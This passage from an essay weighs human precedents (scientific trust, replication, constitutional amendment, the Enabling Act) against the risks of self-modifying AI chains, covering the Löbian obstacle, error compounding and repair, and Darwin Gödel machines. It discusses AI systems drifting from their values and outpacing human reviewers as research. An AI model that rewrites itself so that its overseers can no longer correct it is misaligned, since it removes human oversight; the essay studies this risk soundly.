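Most people who stopped wondering about Nelson's claim had not checked Tao's argument. They assumed that the people who could check it had done so. The philosopher John Hardwig thought research normally works this way. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he described a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long certain particles last before they decay. Building the equipment and analysing the data took many years of combined labour, and no single author had the time or expertise to do it all. If a person can know only what she has verified herself, none of the 99 authors knew the paper's result.

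Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that this depends on the other person's character as well as her competence. The other person has to be honest, careful and aware of the limits of her knowledge. A scientist who refused to trust anyone would have much less evidence than her colleagues and would be no more rigorous. Hardwig didn't think that peer review and replication could replace trust, since reviewers usually take an author's data on faith and researchers repeat few experiments.

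Mathematicians depend on one another in the same way. When Louis de Branges proved the Bieberbach conjecture in 1984, his argument needed an inequality he couldn't prove. A colleague, Walter Gautschi, tested many cases by computer and telephoned Richard Askey, who recognised the inequality as one he and George Gasper had already proved. Many American mathematicians were sceptical because de Branges had announced mistaken proofs before. A seminar in Leningrad worked through the argument with him and confirmed it.

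Hardwig's argument is mostly about trusting contemporaries and predecessors, whose work already exists, but a handover requires trust in work that nobody has done yet. Scientists build that trust mainly through training. A doctoral student spends years on problems where a supervisor can tell good work from bad, then moves on to problems where the supervisor can't. The supervisor has seen the student's judgement on the earlier problems and expects it to carry over to the new ones. This ordinary inference from experience can go wrong if the new problems differ from the old ones, or if the student was careful only because someone was watching.

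### How often published findings hold up

Replication gives some idea of how far this trust is justified. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 well-known journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect as big as the original. For about 55 per cent of the claims, the replication found a statistically significant result in the same direction. The figure was 49 per cent when each paper counted equally. Another 10 per cent of papers had a significant result in the opposite direction, and the rest showed no clear effect.

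The effects were also much smaller in the replications, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 to 0.10. Some of this drop was to be expected, because the researchers replicated only positive findings, and a finding is more likely to look positive if chance has exaggerated it. The success rate also ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across 13 criteria for success. And a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim was false, since the new study may have differed from the old one in some way that mattered.

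Other projects have had similar or worse results. In two earlier ones, Brian Nosek and his colleagues matched the original results of 39 out of 100 psychology papers and of fewer than half of 50 experiments in cancer biology (The New York Times, 2026). In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported that fewer than half of several dozen biomedical experiments held up when laboratories across Brazil repeated them.

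These numbers are a problem for the argument from precedent, and they are far below the reliability that Fallenstein wanted for a long chain of successors. A randomly chosen claim from these journals had closer to an even chance of replicating. Scientists give more weight to results that several groups have found or that other work depends on than to a random claim, and an important mistake is more likely to attract attention. But the papers had all passed the usual checks, so "we trust it and things turn out fine" is a poor description of what happened.

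Researchers also discovered the problem through these same projects, but doing so took a great deal of effort. The replications were part of SCORE, a larger programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. The programme involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). It began in 2019 and published these results seven years later, so much of the correction came long after others had started relying on the claims.

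### When the leading scientist dies

Later scientists can use replication to overrule earlier ones, but they may be reluctant to try while the earlier ones are still around. Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who had died while still active with similar areas whose leading figures lived on.

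After a leading scientist died, her former collaborators published much less in her area. People who had never worked with her published more, by about 8 per cent on average. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few of the dead scientists had been in a position to keep rivals out by controlling journals or grants. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge a respected leader in her own area. But fewer newcomers entered after her death if her collaborators controlled journals or grants.

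Highly cited papers are not always right, so the study can't show whether the areas ended up closer to the truth. Still, some of the most influential successors were people the leading scientist hadn't trained or worked with, and they might not have entered the field while she was alive. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's setting, a successor exists only because its predecessor approved it. The study suggests that if scientists had held that power over their successors, their fields would have lost some valuable work.

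### Students who disagree

Even the successors scientists choose often reject what they were taught. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford, his former research student at Cambridge, proposed instead that the atom has a tiny, dense nucleus. Two years later Niels Bohr, who had worked in Rutherford's laboratory, revised the model again by restricting electrons to certain orbits. If Thomson had required his students to preserve his beliefs about the atom, physics would have been worse off, and so would Thomson, assuming he cared more about understanding atoms than about being right.

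Students may also reject their teachers' standards of reasoning. Hermann Weyl wrote his doctorate under Hilbert, but in 1921 he publicly sided with L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected some of the logic that Hilbert was trying to defend. Weyl had gone wrong by Hilbert's standards but had learned something by Brouwer's. Briggs's university example raised the same difficulty.

Scientific succession therefore doesn't preserve beliefs, and preserves methods only loosely. Perhaps it preserves an aim, such as finding out how atoms work. But other scientists partly keep that aim in place, because they won't accept a student's results just because they suit the student. People who want an AI system to pass on a particular goal unchanged want something scientists have rarely tried to do.

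No scientist has ever waited for a theory of trust before relying on successors, and the achievements of science are far too large to put down to luck. This trust seems to work because other people can overrule the successors. Russell was a stranger to Frege's project when he found the contradiction. Nelson's critics could read his outline without anyone's permission, and the replicators tested claims that journals had already accepted. The trustworthiness of successors alone is a weaker explanation, because it implies that trust in them is mostly well placed, and the replication results suggest that in some fields it often isn't.

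This second reading still requires trust, because the people who do the overruling have to rely on their own reasoning and on one another. Tao used ordinary mathematics to defend ordinary mathematics, which is a case of Alston's epistemic circularity. If every checker shared the same blind spot, none of them would notice it. The arrangement also works only if people have time to find mistakes and can still undo them. Thomson didn't have to certify Rutherford's judgement in advance, partly because Rutherford had no way to stop other physicists from repeating his experiments.

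## How do institutions guard against their own successors?

Unlike Rutherford, a head of government often has power over the people who might correct him. He may command the army, choose the judges and influence the timing of the next election. Founders of states have therefore put much of their effort into limiting the power of successors they will never meet. James Madison, one of the main framers of the American constitution, warned in 1787 that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Constitutions are awkward evidence for the premise that people trust their successors, because their framers planned for successors who would be foolish, ambitious or corrupt.

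### Limits on people the founders will never meet

Most written constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress normally have to propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states have to ratify it. Some constitutions also forbid certain amendments. In Brazil, as da Silva (2004) explains in *A Fossilised Constitution?*, three-fifths of each house can amend the constitution after two readings, but Congress may not consider a proposal to abolish the federal system, regular elections by secret ballot, the separation of powers or individual rights.

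Other devices limit officials while they are in office. Where power is divided, a president who wants a new law needs the legislature to pass it, and a court may refuse to apply it. Fixed terms limit how long a bad choice can last, and nobody has to prove that the choice was bad. Removal is quicker but requires someone to make a case. An American president loses office if a majority of the House of Representatives impeaches him and two-thirds of the Senate convicts him.

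These devices have a drawback, because fixed terms also remove good leaders and courts sometimes block good laws. Founders who could tell in advance which successors to trust wouldn't need to accept it. They also have to leave enforcement to other successors. A saver who locks her account can rely on the bank to keep it locked, but the judges who restrain a future president will owe their jobs to other future presidents. So founders still have to trust that their successors, including officials, judges and voters, won't all fail at once and in the same direction.

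### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

An amendment rule is part of the constitution, so a later parliament might use it to adopt a different amendment rule. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that this was logically impossible. His example was Article 88 of the Danish constitution, which lays down how to amend the rest. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, gives the argument in three lines, which amount to this:

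1. Parliament may amend the constitution by procedure P, and only by P.
2. Parliament has used P to adopt a new rule, which allows amendment by procedure Q, and only by Q.
3. So the new rule is valid: parliament may amend the constitution by Q, and only by Q.

The third line contradicts the first. If the premises of an argument are consistent, a conclusion that contradicts one of them can't validly follow. Ross thought a new law was valid only if someone could derive it in this way from a law already in force. No written law stands above the amendment rule, so it seemed that nobody could lawfully change that rule.

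Ross compared this to a father who tells his son to stop obeying him. If the son does as he likes because his father told him to, he is still obeying, and his father can take that freedom back with another order.

Ross accepted that people do change amendment rules, and he thought that Danes would regard any attempt to change Article 88 by another route as illegal. So he proposed that an unwritten rule stands above Article 88. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that Article 88 sets up until it names a successor, then obey that successor until it names its own, and so on. The unwritten rule never changes, so each new amendment rule can get its authority from it without contradiction.

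Few people accepted this solution. Da Silva reports an objection from the philosopher Norbert Hoerster, who imagined settlers founding a state on a desert island and adopting Ross's rule. A hundred generations later, their descendants may not know what the settlers agreed, but they need to know only which amendment rule people accept now. The American philosopher Peter Suber adds in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that the only reason to believe in the unwritten rule is that Ross's argument requires it, which doesn't show that the rule exists.

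In 1964, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a simpler answer to an earlier version of Ross's argument. He said that the two rules cover different periods. People use the old procedure until they replace it, and then they use the new one. Ross replied that this removes the legal conflict but not the logical one, since the new rule displaces the old one because the two disagree.

Hart's answer seems good enough. If the first line means that P is the only procedure *until parliament uses P to replace it*, the third line no longer contradicts it. Ross denied this even for a rule that contained those words, but it is hard to see what contradiction is left. In *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Suber concedes that such careful drafting would probably satisfy a logician, but he thinks it wouldn't fit Ross's theory of law, because the new rule would get its authority from a rule that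 no longer exists. Lawyers already accept some cases of this sort. A marriage normally stays valid after parliament repeals the act under which the couple married, although a court usually closes when parliament repeals the statute that created it.

Suber's own solution is to stop treating legal change as a kind of deduction. Two people who have signed a contract can rewrite any clause in it, including the clause about how to make changes, because the contract gets its force from their agreement. Similarly, he argues, an amendment rule gets its force from the officials and citizens who accept it. Suber says in *Self-Application* that 47 American states have used their amendment rules to change those same rules, and that no court has ever struck down such a change. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990), he concludes that a paradox is tolerable in law, but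 a rule that nobody may ever change is not.

Da Silva agrees that acceptance makes the new rule effective, but denies that the change is lawful. On his account, the change breaks the chain of legal authority and starts a new constitution, even if nobody notices. Brazil's present constitution began this way. In 1985 the legislature amended the constitution it had inherited from a military government to summon an assembly to write a new one. Da Silva considers that amendment a usurpation of power, although he thinks the old order was illegitimate.

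Ross's puzzle resembles the Löbian obstacle, since in both cases a set of rules seems unable to justify its replacement. But Hart's point about time doesn't help with Löb's theorem, because agent A1 couldn't prove its successor's reasoning sound even if it planned to shut itself down first. Legal validity is also much weaker than soundness, since a valid amendment can be foolish or cruel. Ross's unwritten rule does authorize an endless line of successors, which A1 couldn't do, but only because it sets no standard for how good they have to be.

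### What Gödel may have found

Someone who can replace an amendment rule can also weaken it, and this may have been what worried Kurt Gödel. In December 1947 he went before a judge to become an American citizen, with Albert Einstein and the economist Oskar Morgenstern as his witnesses. *Gödel's Constitutional Quarrel* (2020) quotes Morgenstern's September 1971 memorandum about the hearing. The judge asked about the government of Austria, where Gödel had lived. Gödel answered that it had been a republic, but its constitution had allowed it to become a dictatorship. When the judge said this couldn't happen in America, Gödel replied, "Oh, yes. I can prove it," and the judge changed the subject.

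Morgenstern wrote his account 24 years after the hearing and got some details wrong, including the year. McGill University's *Gödel and the Constitution of the United States* reproduces another account, in which Gödel told Morgenstern the day before the hearing that he had found a logical and legal way to transform the country. Neither man recorded what it was.

Later writers have had to guess what flaw Gödel saw in the U.S. Constitution. The legal scholar F. E. Guerra-Pujol (2013), in *Gödel's Loophole*, suspects Article V, the amendment rule, because it can be used on itself to make later amendments easier. A movement with enough support to lower the threshold once could then lose much of that support and still pass its next amendment. Another suggestion is that a bare majority in Congress could admit enough small new states to ratify whatever it wanted, but Guerra-Pujol thinks this would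 take too many conspirators.

In his conjecture, each step would be lawful under the rule in force at the time, even if nobody who accepted the first rule would have accepted the result. This wouldn't require a contradiction in the constitution. Gödel had seen something similar while working in Vienna. In March 1933, the Austrian chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss prevented parliament from meeting and began to govern by decree under an emergency law of 1917.

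### The Enabling Act and the Basic Law

On 23 March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Weimar constitution of 1919 allowed any of its provisions to be amended if two-thirds of members were present and two-thirds of those present voted in favour. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94.

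None of the 81 Communist deputies voted on the Enabling Act, because the police had arrested many of them and the others had fled or gone into hiding. Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber. But Hitler would still have had two-thirds of the votes if every absent deputy had attended and voted against him. The Catholic Centre Party and several smaller parties supported the Act, partly out of fear and partly because they believed Hitler's promises.

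Lawyers have disputed whether a vote held under these threats was lawful, but it had the form of a lawful vote, which made it easier for judges and civil servants to keep working for the government. The Act also contained limits meant to protect the upper house and the president's powers. Within 18 months the government had abolished the upper house, and Hitler had taken over the presidency.

With its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, West Germany tried to prevent a repeat of the Nazi takeover. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The clause doesn't list itself among the things it protects, so a large enough majority might try to repeal it first and then abolish democracy.

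The Brazilian jurist Ferreira Filho defended this two-step route for Brazil, whose clause has the same gap, because he thought the constitution would otherwise fossilize. Da Silva replies that a body can't extend the powers a higher authority gave it. The Brazilian constitution doesn't forbid the president to enlarge his own powers either, but nobody thinks he may. Few German lawyers accept the two-step route.

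Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional scholar who left Germany after the Nazis took power, doubted that unamendable clauses would work against arbitrary power. Such a clause would have made the Enabling Act plainly illegal in 1933, but its illegality would have stopped Hitler only if enough judges, officials and soldiers had refused to obey him.

The Basic Law also created a constitutional court, which can strike down an amendment that violates Article 79(3). But the court's judgement can fail too. In 1970 it upheld an amendment on secret surveillance by five votes to three, and German legal scholars almost unanimously condemned its reading of the clause.

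### Should one generation bind the next?

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. By then, most of the people who had agreed to a constitution would be gone, so he wanted constitutions, laws and public debts to expire unless the living renewed them. He called enforcing a constitution for longer "an act of force and not of right" (Liberty Fund, *Thomas Jefferson on whether the American Constitution is binding*).

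Jefferson foresaw the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that this power is weaker than it seems, because factions capture legislatures, bribes corrupt them, and the people can't easily meet to overrule them. A law with an expiry date needs active support to continue, while a permanent law can continue without it if someone can block its repeal.

Madison replied to Jefferson in February 1790, and *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2025) describes the exchange as exposing a clear division between them. Madison thought that a government that kept expiring would lose the respect people have for old institutions and would encourage factions to fight over each renewal. If the factions failed to agree in time, there might be no government. Property would also lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry. He also argued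 that if nobody is bound by what they didn't expressly accept, newcomers aren't bound by majority rule either, so every decision would have to be unanimous.

Madison also pointed out that the dead leave benefits as well as burdens. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises his argument that the living owe something for the improvements they have inherited. For example, a country that borrows to resist an invasion does so partly for people not yet born, who can fairly repay some of the money.

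These are good reasons to leave a constitution in force until somebody changes it, but they don't justify a rule that nobody may ever change. Madison and his colleagues temporarily put some matters beyond amendment. Article V, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress stop the import of slaves. If founders make a rule permanent, any mistake in it becomes permanent too. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber also objects that irrevocable rules increase their makers' freedom by reducing that of their descendants.

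The best defence of the German clause is that it protects later generations from one another. A generation that abolished elections would take far more freedom from its successors than the founders did by requiring elections. But this argument is much stronger for elections and free speech than for the division of Germany into states.

### How long constitutions last

Jefferson's 19 years is close to how long constitutions usually last. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) report in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that the average constitution since 1789 has lasted 17 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than 19. According to The Local, 14 of the 900 or so national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years by 2014.

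Wars and other crises make a constitution more likely to fail, and Elkins and colleagues treat ambitious leaders as one of the main threats. They also found that constitutions tend to last longer if many people took part in adopting them, if they are fairly easy to amend, and if they are detailed. According to *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, ease of amendment helps because people who can't adjust a constitution to new circumstances will eventually have to replace it. Courts can make some of these adjustments by reinterpreting the text.

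Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and members of parliament can propose an amendment in one term but vote on it only after the next election. This makes changes possible but gives voters time to object. The American constitution is older, though it has none of the three features. In The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), the researchers describe it as the work of a small group who ignored their instructions, short on detail and very hard to change. (The programme that published their paper got all its money from Norway's foreign ministry.)

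These are correlations, and a peaceful country may find it easier both to write an inclusive constitution and to keep it. If the correlations are causal, though, founders who want a constitution to last should usually let their successors revise it. The successors may then remove something the founders cared about. Norway's original constitution barred Jews from the country. Parliament removed the ban in 1851, which made the constitution better even though it went against the founders' wishes.

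### Surviving without keeping the purpose

The Ford Foundation, according to some of its critics, abandoned its founders as it grew. Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set it up in 1936, and the family's gifts of company shares later made it one of the richest foundations in the world. In December 1976 Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, resigned after 33 years as a trustee. In his letter he called the foundation a creature of capitalism and complained that it was hard to find any recognition of this in its work. He asked the trustees to consider whether the system that had made the foundation possible was worth preserving.

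Henry Ford II's letter, which people who worry about donors' intentions often cite as proof of value drift, shows that he disliked how the foundation had turned out. It is weak evidence about what the founders, his father and grandfather, wanted. The foundation's charter committed it only to scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare, and didn't mention defending capitalism. The family had also given away the shares partly to avoid taxes that could have made it lose control of the car company. Henry Ford II had himself led the foundation when it adopted a much broader programme in 1950.

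Some donors have avoided the problem by leaving their successors less to decide. The American manufacturer John M. Olin was troubled by what had happened at the Ford Foundation and wanted his own foundation to spend its money within a generation of his death, and it closed in 2005. A foundation that closes on a set date gives up any good it might have done later, but its money can't be spent by future trustees on causes the donor would have hated.

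Survival is a poor measure of an institution's success. The Olin Foundation closed because it had done what its founder asked. Sweden replaced its 1809 constitution in 1974 and remained a democracy, though a measure based on survival would count the old constitution as a failure. Hitler never formally repealed the Weimar constitution, so it still existed on paper long after it had stopped restraining him.

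The institutions that come to mind are also a biased sample. Old universities, churches and parliaments are easy to cite as examples of successful handovers, while most of those that collapsed are forgotten. Even if luck alone had decided which ones lasted, the survivors' rules would still look wise. Elkins and colleagues largely avoid this problem by counting failed constitutions as well as surviving ones. Their figures deserve more weight than any list of old institutions, and they don't suggest that founders are good at making arrangements that last.

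Most of these failures were survivable. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, and each time one failed, people were able to write another. The Weimar constitution is the more worrying precedent. Once Hitler had closed the lawful ways of removing him, no German institution managed to do it, and nobody could draft the Basic Law until foreign armies had defeated the country.

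## Does it matter that people change slowly and cannot rewrite their own minds?

People who reject the human precedent mostly point to two differences between people and self-modifying machines. People go through far fewer handovers, each of which takes longer, and they can't directly edit their own brains. A machine that could edit itself could probably do so very often, but frequent change and self-editing can also occur separately. For example, a company might replace a machine's software every night without giving the machine any say, and a surgeon might alter a patient's brain only once.

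### A billion changes in a row

In 2013, Sinick said that people constantly make small changes to themselves without serious problems. Yudkowsky replied that people don't make billions of these changes in succession. The human example therefore can't show that human-quality reasoning is good enough for a machine that makes billions of changes to itself.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose each handover independently has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and nobody ever repairs a failure. The chance that the line of successors is still sound after ten handovers is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. After 1,000 handovers it is about 1 in 23,000. Keeping a 90 per cent chance after a billion handovers would require a risk of about 1 in 10 billion at each one.

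| Chance of failure at each handover | Still sound after 10 | After 1,000 | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.999% | 99.9% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10 billion | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 90% |

Even a perfect human record couldn't establish a failure rate as low as 1 in 10 billion. Someone who has watched 100 handovers without a failure can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10 billion, she would need to watch about 30 billion handovers without a failure.

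In her exchange with Steinhardt, Fallenstein worried about a chain in which programmers build the first AI, which builds the second, and so on up to number 1,000,000. Number 999,999 is far cleverer than the programmers and builds the last machine using design principles they don't understand. The programmers can't examine that machine in advance, so they need a general reason to expect every machine in the chain to build only safe ones. The first AI needs such a reason too, because it isn't clever enough to understand the millionth either.

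Sinick asked why an AI would need to make billions of successive changes when people don't. Yudkowsky had already said that there might be many gains from small changes, and that he wanted an AI to be as free as possible to modify itself while still knowing that it was sane and stable. This explains why a designer might want to allow so many changes, but it doesn't show that an AI has to make them. A designer who doubted the AI's reliability could allow fewer.

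It is also unclear what counts as one change. A person's brain changes physically all the time, and someone whose brain changed once a second would reach a billion changes shortly before turning 32. Yudkowsky wasn't counting changes like these, since nobody chooses them. But they show that a large number of changes isn't dangerous in itself. Most of these changes are tiny, and the person is corrected by experience and other people along the way.

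### Linked failures and repairs

The multiplication above assumes that failures at different handovers are independent. Suppose a designer checks every successor with the same method, which has a 90 per cent chance of being sound and catching every failure, and a 10 per cent chance of having a flaw that lets a failure through at a tenth of all handovers. The risk at the first handover is still 1 per cent, but the chance that nothing has gone wrong after a billion handovers is now 90 per cent instead of practically zero, because all the failures depend on the same possible flaw.

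A good reason to want a formal theory of self-trust is that a single argument covering every handover would put most of the risk in one place, where people could study it before relying on it. Any other general method that worked would have the same advantage.

Statistical tests can also limit the total risk without proof. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) let a system accept a change only if a test shows that it is an improvement, and they divide a fixed chance of error among all the changes. If the total is 10 per cent, for example, the first change might get 5 per cent, the second 2.5 per cent, and so on, so the sum never passes 10 per cent however many changes there are. On that schedule, the 30th change gets about 1 in 11 billion. A test that strict needs a lot of evidence and rejects many real improvements.

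The guarantee also covers only what the test measures, so a change that raises the score counts as an improvement even if it damages something nobody measured. Wu and colleagues tried the method only in a short demonstration, which they say didn't test the error rate over a long run. Fallenstein wanted confidence about situations nobody can test, and sampling can't provide that.

People rarely have anything like this reliability, and they get by because many failures are reversible. Suppose that at each step 1 per cent of sound systems go wrong, and that someone repairs 10 per cent of the faulty ones. In the long run, the number of failures has to match the number of repairs. If s is the share of systems that are sound, then:

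0.01 × s = 0.10 × (1 − s)

So s is 0.10 divided by 0.11, or about 91 per cent, and it stays there after a thousand steps or a billion. Without repair, the same failure rate brought it close to zero after a thousand steps.

This is a much better model of how sciences and governments survive, and it seriously weakens Yudkowsky's reply. Someone can trust a long line of successors without believing that none of them will ever go wrong. But a typical line would still be faulty for one step in eleven, and over a billion steps it would go wrong about nine million times. That might be acceptable in a program that sorts photographs, but not in one whose first failure could do permanent damage.

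The calculation also assumes that a fault never affects whatever does the repairing. If one failure in a thousand did, and nobody could fix anything afterwards, half of all lines would be beyond repair after about 76,000 steps, and almost none would survive a million. For 90 per cent of them to survive a billion steps, no more than about one failure in 86 million could damage the means of repair. Repair therefore makes ordinary mistakes tolerable, but failures that prevent further repair still have to be as rare as Fallenstein feared.

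Speed also matters because human reviewers can fix fewer faults between changes when systems change faster. Suppose reviewers find and fix 10 per cent of faulty systems each month. If each system changes once a month, about 91 per cent will be sound in the long run. If each changes 1,000 times a month, and each change is as risky as before, reviewers working at the same rate fix only about 0.01 per cent of faulty systems between changes, and the share of sound systems falls to about 1 per cent. A designer could use automated reviewers that keep pace with the changes, but she would then have to trust those reviewers too.

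Only some imperfections get worse with repeated self-modification. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studied agents that could change themselves in any way at any time, without outside correction. An agent that had slightly wrong goals or beliefs, but always chose what it judged best, lost something from the start. Its losses didn't grow, because it had no reason to accept a modification that looked worse to it.

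An agent that sometimes made slightly worse choices could deteriorate exponentially. Suppose its choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, and that it values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of the same reward now. Its worst possible loss after t steps, up to everything there is to lose, is:

ε / γ^(t − 1)

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the possible loss doubles about every 69 steps. The most an agent can lose on this scale is 100, and it could lose that much after a little over 900 steps. Because the agent discounts the future, it counts a disaster that far off as a loss of less than 0.01 today, which is within its margin of error. It may therefore accept a modification that leads to the disaster.

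Tětek and colleagues analyzed the worst case and don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. But people also choose imperfectly and care less about the distant future than about tomorrow. If they could change themselves however they liked, the same thing might happen to them, so people may be stable partly because they can't change themselves that freely.

### What counts as rewriting your own mind?

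Yudkowsky used "self-modification" to mean deciding, through high-level deliberation, to edit one's own low-level algorithms directly. Changing your diet to think differently didn't count. He invited anyone who disliked this usage to substitute the word "fzoom", defined to have only this meaning.

People have never rewritten their own minds, partly because they couldn't read their own neural circuits even if someone showed the circuits to them. Yudkowsky said that human mathematicians reason more powerfully than the standard systems of set theory, even with strong axioms added. But nobody knows how they do it, or what might change if somebody edited a particular neural circuit.

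A commenter replied that a forecaster who upgrades her computer and a person who adopts Bayes' rule don't run into the Löbian obstacle. The commenter asked why, if the reason was that neither is editing low-level algorithms, the obstacle should arise only for people who do.

It doesn't matter, because the obstacle from Löb's theorem depends on whether a reasoner demands a proof that its successor's proofs are reliable. Agent A1 in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper meets the obstacle even though it builds a separate machine and never changes its own code. Someone who could edit her own neurons would avoid it if she judged each edit by trying it out. So people's inability to rewrite their own minds doesn't explain how they avoid the obstacle.

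Self-rewriting matters more for how badly things can go wrong. A woman who practises Bayes' rule for years will still get hungry, dislike pain and love her children. If she could edit her brain directly, she might change any of these in an afternoon, along with her ability to notice that she had made a mistake. The forecaster is safer because her new computer can't affect her ability to look out of the window and see that it's raining.

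People can lose the ability to correct themselves by learning a new way of thinking, even though they cannot rewrite their own minds. A man who joins a sect, for example, may learn through ordinary persuasion to treat every doubt as a temptation, and then nothing he notices will make him leave. This usually takes longer than self-rewriting would, though, and his family may see it happening.

### The emulated Steinhardt

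Fallenstein proposed a thought experiment in which a human mind can change quickly and rewrite itself. Somebody makes a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as he does. The emulation wants to become superintelligent while keeping its values, so that it can save the world. It tries to make billions of changes to itself, most of them small, and uses careful human reasoning to decide which are safe.

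She expected one of two outcomes. The emulation might end up with very different values or stop working. Or it might think hard about how confident it had to be in each change, realise that ordinary reasoning couldn't make it that confident, and decide not to make a billion changes. Formally verified proofs were the only way she knew for a person to be confident enough about most of the changes. She would have thought the Löbian obstacle less important in practice if someone had convinced her that the emulation could succeed without such proofs.

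Steinhardt didn't offer one. He said the safety of such an emulation didn't describe their disagreement well, and returned to his complaint that the case for studying Löb's theorem was too abstract. He thought MIRI should have tested that case on concrete examples, and that the ones he knew from AI and program verification counted against it.

Fallenstein replied that she didn't think ordinary human reasoning ran into the obstacle either, but she didn't think such reasoning could make anyone confident enough. She couldn't describe a real self-rewriting AI that would run into the obstacle, because nobody could yet describe any real self-rewriting AI. She guessed that Steinhardt expected some way of reasoning, closer to human thought than to logic, to be safe enough for an AI that modified itself. She thought this was possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find such a way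 of reasoning.

The two disagreed less than it seemed. Both accepted that people don't get stuck on Löb's theorem, so they differed only on how much reliability an AI would need and where to look for it. Fallenstein had the better argument about how much is needed, if the emulation really has to make a billion changes and can't undo them.

But an emulation, unlike a person, could save a copy of itself before each change, run the old and new versions side by side for a year, and let the old version decide whether to keep the new one. This would make repair much easier at first. Eventually, though, the new version might be so much cleverer that the old one couldn't tell a good change from a bad one, which is the problem Fallenstein began with.

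The emulation could also stop after a few thousand changes, as in her second outcome. Sinick would presumably have been happy with that, but stopping would be harder to accept if less cautious emulations were competing with this one.

### Does shared biology keep human successors alike?

Students and their teachers have much the same kind of brain, as do office-holders and their successors. Perhaps this similarity limits how far a student or successor can drift, and a machine with a different design would have no such limit. If so, human successions look safer than they would if successors could be anything.

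Deep brain stimulation gives a little evidence about what happens when someone intervenes in a brain directly. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to structures deep in the brain, most often to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. This is far from self-rewriting, because doctors choose the target and adjust the settings, and nobody edits particular thoughts. But it bypasses learning and persuasion, so a large effect on personality would suggest that shared biology protects people only while nobody tampers with it.

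In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham and colleagues (2015) tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients' movement improved, but their persistence scores fell. Relatives reported that the patients had become more likely to act without thinking. The patients themselves reported no such change, as De Haan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Becoming more oneself?*.

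If this is right, it is a small example of a change that other people noticed but the patients themselves could not see. But the study had no untreated comparison group, and the patients were also taking less dopamine medication after surgery. The study also used several personality scales, which made it more likely that some scores would change by chance.

Other studies disagree with one another. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* and complained of a lack of randomised trials. In a corrected table from their *Corrigendum* (2023), two studies found no change in novelty-seeking, one found either a fall or no change depending on the measure or group, and one found either no change or a rise. For harm avoidance, three found no change and one found a rise.

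Parkinson's disease also alters mood, personality and judgement, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams* emphasises, so a patient might have changed without the electrodes. In 2025, *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* still described the effect of such treatments on personality as unclear. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review from the same year, reports that researchers haven't agreed on what personality is.

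Deep brain stimulation therefore doesn't settle how tightly biology constrains people. In any case, the constraint is loose, since the German deputies who voted for the Enabling Act had the same kind of brain as the 94 who voted against it. Biology may rule out some very strange successors, such as one who cares only about making paper clips, but it allows most of the bad successors that founders have worried about.

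### Programs that rewrite their own code

In 2013, researchers had no capable self-rewriting machine to observe, only Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical *Gödel machine*, which would change its code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a working system that tests changes instead of requiring proofs. They argue that, for most changes to an AI system, nobody can prove in practice that the change will help.

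Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own test performance and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
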